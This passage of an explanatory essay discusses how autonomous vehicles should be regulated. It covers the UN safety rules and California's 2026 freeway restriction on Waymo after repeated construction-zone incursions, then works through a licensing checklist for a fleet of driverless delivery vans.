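Under the UN rules, a manufacturer whose system matches a competent and careful driver must also have a safety management system and a safety case, and must monitor its vehicles in service. A safety management system is a company's set of procedures for finding hazards, assigning responsibility for them and checking changes before release. It is probably the best protection against faults introduced by software updates, such as Waymo's school-bus defect. In the safety case, the company must explain why evidence from one city or software version applies to another. Monitoring can then show whether that explanation was right.

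The FIA, which represents motoring clubs around the world, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) but called them only a beginning. It expects experience on the road to be the real test, and it wants regulators to revise the rules as evidence accumulates. Some of the British workshop participants had a related worry, and one expected companies to put all their effort into an impressive launch and then let standards slip over the years.

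Waymo's own release criteria also go beyond the human comparison, so a version of its software could beat the idealized driver and still not be ready. But the company writes most of the documents for these additional requirements, and a safety case can be persuasive even when the car is dangerous. A human baseline is a useful check because it can show a clear failure that is hard to explain away, at least if someone other than the company chooses the test.

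### California's freeway restriction

In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, although they crash far less often than human drivers. The order took effect on 11 November and, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), covers both the passenger service and driverless testing.

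KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Another appeared to try to get around a traffic break, in which police slow or hold back all traffic on a freeway. Waymo's cars had also driven into construction zones on 18 May, and restrictions and corrective measures had followed. The DMV concluded that the freeway service posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the incursions kept happening.

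Waymo replied that nobody was hurt at the Highway 101 site and that its cars hit nothing (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It still suspended freeway driving in all five areas that had the service (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo had already stopped freeway rides in California once that year over safety problems (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

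Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, so its good crash record was not evidence about them. A test against NIEON would not have revealed the problem either, because a car can enter a closed lane or pass a stopped school bus without causing a conflict.

The lack of collisions is only mildly reassuring. A road crew working behind cones isn't expecting traffic, and a few cars passing through without hitting anyone is little evidence that the next hundred will do the same. The repeat incidents are more worrying because they suggest that the measures taken after May had not solved the problem.

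The strongest argument for Waymo is that human drivers also enter work zones, and the DMV based its order on repeated incursions, not on a finding that Waymo's cars enter them at a higher rate. The restriction could even cause some crashes if passengers return to human drivers. But the DMV still allowed Waymo to operate on city streets, where most of the company's evidence comes from, and said it would lift the restriction once Waymo had shown that its corrections worked. The restriction is a reasonable response to a specific hazard, even if the fleet as a whole is safer than an attentive human.

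### Why the ideal might be enough

There is a good argument that beating the idealized baseline should be enough to deploy. A self-driving car that crashes less often than a driver who never lapses is very likely to be an improvement on whichever driver it replaces. Society lets teenagers drive after a short test, with no safety case, and courts require only reasonable care of them. Each further requirement for the car delays its deployment, and during that delay people die in crashes it would have avoided.

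This is a strong reason not to demand a large additional margin. Once a car has convincingly beaten lapse-free drivers, a regulator shouldn't hold it back until it is five times as safe as the average driver just because survey respondents prefer that figure.

The argument is a weaker reason to drop the other requirements. It assumes the comparison covers everything the car will do, which was not true of Waymo's freeway driving. It also assumes the car will keep driving as it did when the company collected the evidence, but a software update can change that in every car at once.

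The harm from delay is also a weak argument against monitoring and withdrawal rules, because they take effect mainly after launch. A regulator can accept much of the argument against delay by allowing a small fleet early and keeping the power to stop it.

### A worked checklist

Suppose a company wants to run 20 driverless delivery vans, and later 500, on city streets at up to 30 mph. The company says the vans outperform an attentive human driver. Average drivers in the city have 4 injury crashes per million miles. The licensing authority asks six questions.

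| Item | Question | What the company submits |
|---|---|---|
| Comparator | Which human do the vans have to beat? | "An attentive driver" |
| Validation | Does the modeled driver perform like real ones? | 1,200 simulated conflicts, 20 of which attentive people also drove in a simulator |
| Margin | How much better are the vans, and how certain is that? | 4 injury crashes in 5 million driverless miles in a similar city |
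| Excluded behaviors | Which faults would the comparison miss? | Records of 300 stopped school buses and 40 lane closures, with no violations |
| Monitoring | How would anyone notice a new fault? | Monthly crash reports |
| Grounds for withdrawal | What would suspend or narrow the permission? | Nothing |

**Comparator.** "Attentive" doesn't specify how quickly the driver responds or how fast the driver passes a school, so the authority has the company write both down. For the crash record, the authority sets the rate for lapse-free drivers at half the average, or 2 injury crashes per million miles. Goodall's data are consistent with anything from 26% to 66% of the average, so the authority states publicly that choosing half is a judgment.

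The vans collide less often than the modeled driver, but probably more often than the people it represents. In the 1,200 conflicts, the modeled driver collides 168 times (14%) and the vans 132 times (11%). In the 20 conflicts that people also drove, the people collided in 10% of 400 attempts and the model in 14%. If people did equally well in the rest, they would have about 120 collisions, fewer than the vans. The authority has the company adjust the model until it matches people, then tests the vans on conflicts the company has never seen. The vans fail at first and pass with a revised version of the software.

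**Margin.** Lapse-free drivers would be expected to have 10 injury crashes over the vans' 5 million miles, and the vans had 4. If the vans were only as safe as those drivers, they would have had 4 or fewer about 3% of the time, so they meet a 95% standard. With a fifth crash, they would have missed it. But the older software drove those miles, so the authority treats the record as encouraging and approves only the first 20 vans.

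**Excluded behaviors.** The company replays the school buses and lane closures with the revised software and again finds no violations. If the replays are realistic, the authority can be 95% confident that the vans would illegally pass fewer than 1% of stopped buses. There are only 40 lane closures, so the vans could be getting as many as 7% of those wrong. The authority keeps the vans away from roadworks until they have handled 300 closures with a safety driver. The simulated conflicts don't test driving past schools at drop-off time, so the authority also sets a speed limit for that.

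**Monitoring.** If each van drives 100 miles a day, the 20 vans will need 500 days to cover a million miles. Even if they only matched lapse-free drivers, they would average one injury crash every 250 days, so the authority would learn very little from monthly crash reports in the first year. It asks instead for weekly counts of traffic violations and of mistakes by remote staff, along with the number of situations in which each could have occurred. The company must also give notice of every software release.

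**Grounds for withdrawal.** The authority writes the grounds for withdrawing permission before launch, when no recent crash is influencing the decision. Two injury crashes in the first 100,000 miles will suspend the service while investigators review them, since vans as good as lapse-free drivers would have less than a 2% chance of that many. If a violation recurs after the company says it has fixed the cause, the vans lose permission to operate in that situation. To get it back, the company must show that the vans now handle that situation correctly, and additional miles on other streets won't count.
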